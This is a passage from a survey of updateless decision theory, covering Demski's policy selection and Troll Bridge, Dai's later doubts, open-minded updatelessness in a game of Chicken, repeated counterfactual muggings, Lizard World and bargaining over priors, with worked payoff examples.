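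The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can think for longer than the predictor. An agent that thinks before choosing can work out what the predictor did, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor learns to expect this. If the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the calculation, it chooses to take only the opaque box, and the predictor foresees this. Demski adds a variation in which the predictor fills the opaque box whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box. The agent then does best by taking only that box slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns it just under $1,000,050 on average with the usual payoffs.

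How early an agent must select its policy depends on the problem. In another of Demski's examples, a creator inspects an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent loses some utility by planting, but it prefers this to never having existed. It will choose to plant only if it selects its policy before it knows that it exists. Yet it seems quite reasonable for an agent's very first beliefs to include facts about itself, and an agent that starts with those beliefs sees no reason to plant.

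The proposal doesn't specify when to stop thinking and choose a policy. An agent that wants to pay when the digit takes ten seconds to compute must choose within ten seconds, so it must also take seriously many possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out. Demski acknowledges this trade-off and calls the method a "dirty trick" that solves more problems than any other known trick. A commenter suggested using a still earlier state of the inductor to decide how to use the early one. But a respondent to the 2017 post pointed out that the inductor's earliest beliefs are too poor to show which information will matter, and doubted that information divides neatly into things to ignore and things to update on.

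By 2019 Demski thought the difficulty was deeper. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of its beliefs when it has run for only a short time. An agent can choose the policy of waiting until it has thought more, but only if its early beliefs reflect how bad they are. Ideally, an agent would start with beliefs that already allowed for everything later calculation might show, but nobody had found such beliefs. The 2017 method also fixes the policy permanently, so an agent that later thinks of a better way to choose policies can use it only if the original policy happens to allow this.

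Demski sketches an argument, not yet checked in detail, that policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent sometimes acts at random so that it can learn about acts it usually avoids. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses during one of these experiments and otherwise leaves it alone, so the agent should cross whenever it isn't experimenting. But suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make that conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, which is also used to show that two FairBots cooperate, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays off the bridge. Giving the agent less time to choose a policy only delays this, because that time still has to grow from one problem to the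 next, and the agent eventually finds the proof.

### Dai's later doubts

Dai, who began UDT, is no longer sure that it is on the right track. His *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists problems that he had tried to solve, or hoped others would, before he mostly left decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He thinks that presenting UDT as a clear advance may have been a mistake, and that it might have interested more academic philosophers as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

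Some of Dai's doubts concern the standpoint from which an agent chooses. He knows of no workable way to ignore the results of calculations, and so no way to stop commitment races in which agents compete over the order in which they reason. Preferences that refer to oneself are another problem. A person who is about to be copied may care equally about both copies, but each copy will later care mostly about itself. Going back to an earlier standpoint would therefore change the agent's goals as well as its probabilities. People seem to have such preferences, but UDT can't represent them, as the Bomb case showed. Dai also asks where an agent would get the preferences that replace self-locating beliefs in the updateless account, such as Sleeping Beauty's preference for total or average profit.

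His list includes a case in which causal agents do better. Most of a population follows UDT, a few follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose 90% are UDT agents and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemmas. A UDT agent expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if agents like it cooperate and 1 if they defect, so it cooperates. A causal agent defects and expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The causal agent can then ask the UDT agents, "Why ain'cha rich?" They can answer that defecting would have made them even poorer, but they don't accept this kind of answer from two-boxers.

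### Possibilities the agent never considered

In all these cases the agent could list the possibilities. In other cases, an agent may be unaware of a possibility, just as a person can be halfway through a board game before discovering an important rule. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility that would have changed its plan. They expect this to happen most often to agents that commit early, which commitment races encourage.

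An agent that is certain one of two hypotheses is true will never come to believe a third by conditioning on evidence. A *closed-minded* updateless agent that discovers a new possibility ignores it and keeps to its plan. This makes it dynamically consistent, but it may do very badly, and its plan may no longer make sense, for instance if it discovers a rule that forbids its next move. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start over all the possibilities it now recognises. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those consistent with what it has already done. This is close to Meacham's idea of doing what one would have bound oneself to do, except that the agent may never have held that prior.

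The authors' example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, who moves first after foreseeing her whole policy. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she swerves after the predictor has gone straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor picks the best reply to her policy, so it swerves if she would go straight regardless and goes straight if she would give way. A crazy predictor always goes straight. If Alice's prior gives a probability of p to the predictor being crazy, then

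- going straight whatever happens is worth p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p
- swerving if the predictor goes straight is worth −1, whichever kind it is

She should therefore plan to swerve if p is above one tenth.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. The predictor goes straight instead, and she then realizes it might be crazy. If she updates on this and chooses in the moment, she compares −1 for swerving with −10 for going straight and swerves, however rare she thinks crazy predictors are. If she is closed-minded, she goes straight. If she is open-minded, she works out what p should have been before the predictor moved. If p is 50%, going straight is worth −5, so she swerves. If p is 5%, going straight is worth −0.5, so she goes straight.

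| How Alice chooses | If p should have been 5% | If p should have been 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Updates and chooses in the moment | Swerves | Swerves |
| Closed-minded | Goes straight | Goes straight |
| Open-minded | Goes straight | Swerves |

The result for 5% is as hard to accept as taking the left box in Bomb. A normal predictor would have foreseen that this Alice would go straight and would have swerved, so she can tell that she is facing a crazy one, and she crashes anyway. Open-mindedness corrects a plan that left something out, but it doesn't protect an agent from bad luck that a better prior already included.

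### Paying for the same coin every week

LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the name for any approach that lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski's 2024 version goes further than Macé and colleagues' because it would also let an agent gradually give up possibilities it had thought of from the start.

Demski begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. After a coin lands heads, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. Each week Omega returns and asks for another $100, based on the same toss. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. Judged from the prior, each payment is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks, it has spent $10,000 for the sake of a world it has known all along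 isn't the real one. Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by then, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

Several readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* did not feel this way. One pointed out that Omega could just as well come once and ask for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already partly agree, but thought a second example worked better.

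In that example, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update and choose in the moment. Omega operates on Earth. Let R be the lizards' reward in dollars. A policy of paying Omega gains ½ × $4,950 in expectation and gives up ½ × R, so the agent refuses to pay if R is above $4,950. Even at a prior probability of 1% for Lizard World, the agent refuses if R is above $490,050. Decades of living on Earth don't change this, because the agent never lowers the probability it gives to Lizard World.

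So the familiar claim that UDT pays Omega assumes a prior with nothing like Lizard World in it. Agents need broad priors to learn what sort of world they live in, and a broad prior will contain many such worlds. One commenter replied that worlds with the opposite incentive might cancel them out. Demski admitted overstating the case but didn't expect the cancellation to be exact. Another commenter objected that an agent that updates can be just as badly misled, for example by a strong initial belief in a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski granted this but thought UDT was worse off, because an agent that updates can at least dismiss Lizard World once it is sure it lives on Earth.

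Demski describes a possible remedy called "Eventual Learning". At each moment the agent applies UDT from beliefs it held, or could have held, at some earlier moment, and this earlier moment also moves forward without limit. Suppose the agent always uses its beliefs from a year ago. It pays Omega for 52 weeks, $5,200 in total, and then stops because the beliefs it chooses from now include the coin's result. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, since its year-old beliefs never include the latest toss. It also stops caring about Lizard World a year after ruling it out.

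This agent isn't dynamically consistent. Before the toss, it would want to bind itself to pay beyond the first year, since each further week is worth another $4,950 in expectation. In 2024, Demski replied in part that nobody had proved UDT free of the same fault. That reply is weaker now, because *Understanding Trust*, which Demski co-wrote a year later, sketches such a proof for UDT 1.1 under one assumption. Demski also argued, and this still holds, that an agent has reason to keep to its prior only if it trusts that prior, and that an agent that knows its first beliefs were largely nonsense doesn't trust them. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and uses it mainly to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn.

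Another suggestion, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor, treats the prior as the outcome of a bargain between possible worlds. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds rather than the average. This is the Nash bargaining solution if both worlds are left with nothing when they fail to agree.

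| Times it pays | Wealth after tails | Wealth after heads | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

The agent should pay every time if it maximizes the average, but only twice if it maximizes the product. The same reasoning might limit how much an agent with a broad prior gives up for the sake of Lizard World, which would require large sacrifices in every other world. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy. Its main weakness is that the agent gains nothing from the deal if the coin lands heads. If failing to agree left both the heads and tails sides with their $500, the heads side would refuse to pay even once, so Demski has to imagine a larger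 bargain in which it gets something back.

### Learning which prior is right

Demski's deeper argument is about trust in the prior. Suppose we can build an AI system with exactly the right goals and only have to give it a prior. A defender of UDT would want it to use ours, but we can't write ours down, so the defender would have the system work it out. If the system has narrowed this down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of them would be catastrophic according to the correct one, the defender surely wants it to find out which is correct and then use that one, which is updating. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still finding out which prior we should endorse.

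A commenter replied that ordinary UDT can already do this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. The best policy is to do the calculation and then open the one with the $100, so the agent learns what it needs to without changing its prior.

This works only if an act's value depends solely on the world in which the agent performs it. In Demski's counterexample, an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses about what is worth making. On the first, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and puppies are worth nothing. On the second, puppies are worth 90 and rainbows nothing. The agent will learn which hypothesis is true. Making whatever the true hypothesis values is then worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. But suppose each hypothesis also gives full value to what the agent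 would make in the world where the other is true. Always making rainbows is now worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while making whatever the true hypothesis values is still worth 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies are valuable.

The commenter wasn't sure that hypotheses of this kind make sense. Demski replied that they are mathematically possible, and that if they are nonsense, that counts against a theory that lets them influence every later choice. This seems right, but it shows only that a broad prior can prevent learning. It doesn't identify which parts of the prior an agent should give up.

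Another critic argued that no general rule can do so, for the same reason that came up with commitment races. Somebody might punish the agent for changing its mind about anything, including which prior to endorse. Demski suggested accepting such offers only some of the time, to get part of the benefit of ignoring information without losing too much in any one world. The critic answered that each decision still involves the full trade-off. Both are right, so the best mixture again depends on the prior.

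### Objections to reconstructing a prior

Macé and colleagues make a narrower proposal, which avoids some of this trouble by changing the prior only when the agent thinks of something new. This requires distinguishing between gaining a concept and learning a fact, but in their own example one event does both. When the predictor goes straight, Alice gets the idea of a crazy predictor and also strong evidence that she is facing one. The proposal requires her to keep the idea and discard the evidence.

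They would have her use general principles that assign a prior to any set of possibilities, so that it doesn't matter how an idea came to her. She might consider, for example, what evolutionary processes shape the predictors she could meet, and how often these would produce a crazy one. This is a good answer for Alice, although she has also learned what she knows about evolution, and has to decide whether it counts as part of the prior. The answer doesn't yet help with mathematics. An agent may think of a conjecture and see its proof in the same minute, and it would need a prior probability for something it knows to be certain. Macé and colleagues set aside how to assign such priors, so the objection still applies to logical facts.

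The reconstructed prior may also be arbitrary. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. If A had 60% and B had 40%, and a new possibility gets 20%, then A falls to 48% and B to 32%. Macé and colleagues note that this rule places no direct limit on what the new possibility gets. In Alice's case it doesn't constrain the new prior, because she began with only one hypothesis. They also report an objection by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson that a new possibility can itself be evidence about how the old ones compare, in which case the ratios should change.

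Another option is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each possibility. Macé and colleagues use it as a deliberately unrealistic illustration. Alice then gives "crazy" a probability of one half and swerves. But if she had distinguished ten kinds of normal predictor, "crazy" would get 1/11, which is below one tenth, and she would go straight, so her survival would depend on how finely she happened to divide the alternatives. An agent could revise its principles as well as its list of possibilities, and one of the 2023 authors later confirmed that the proposal was meant to allow this. That makes the prior less accidental but leaves open which principles are right, or whether any are. This is the most serious objection to open-mindedness, because everything else the agent does depends on the answer.

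The remaining objection is that other agents can exploit the revision. Suppose Alice would give crazy predictors a prior of 50% if she thought of them. A normal predictor foresees this and goes straight, which makes her think of crazy predictors, so she swerves and gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved and she would have gotten 0. Macé and colleagues consider a rule that forbids revising a plan whenever this would allow such exploitation. Alice would then always go straight, which by her new prior is worth −5 instead of −1. They show that in general no rule can both prevent exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by the revised prior, and they prefer to follow the best policy.

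Their choice is easy to defend in this game. An Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, and had assigned them 50% probability, would also have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her in the same way. Swerving loses her 1 against normal predictors but avoids a loss of 10 against crazy ones. An open-minded agent might still sometimes want to become closed-minded. A fixed policy may take less computation or be easier for others to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment, and the agent may also fear acquiring beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse.

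The defence is weaker if opponents can choose which ideas to give her. A normal predictor might invent a kind of madness she has never heard of and act it out. If she gives every new hypothesis a generous prior, as the principle of indifference does, each invention has a good chance of making her swerve. She could protect herself by limiting the total probability she ever gives to opponents who ignore her policy, whatever their reasons, to 10%. But she would then crash into every opponent who really was crazy, and the limit would cover only the kinds of threat she could describe beforehand.
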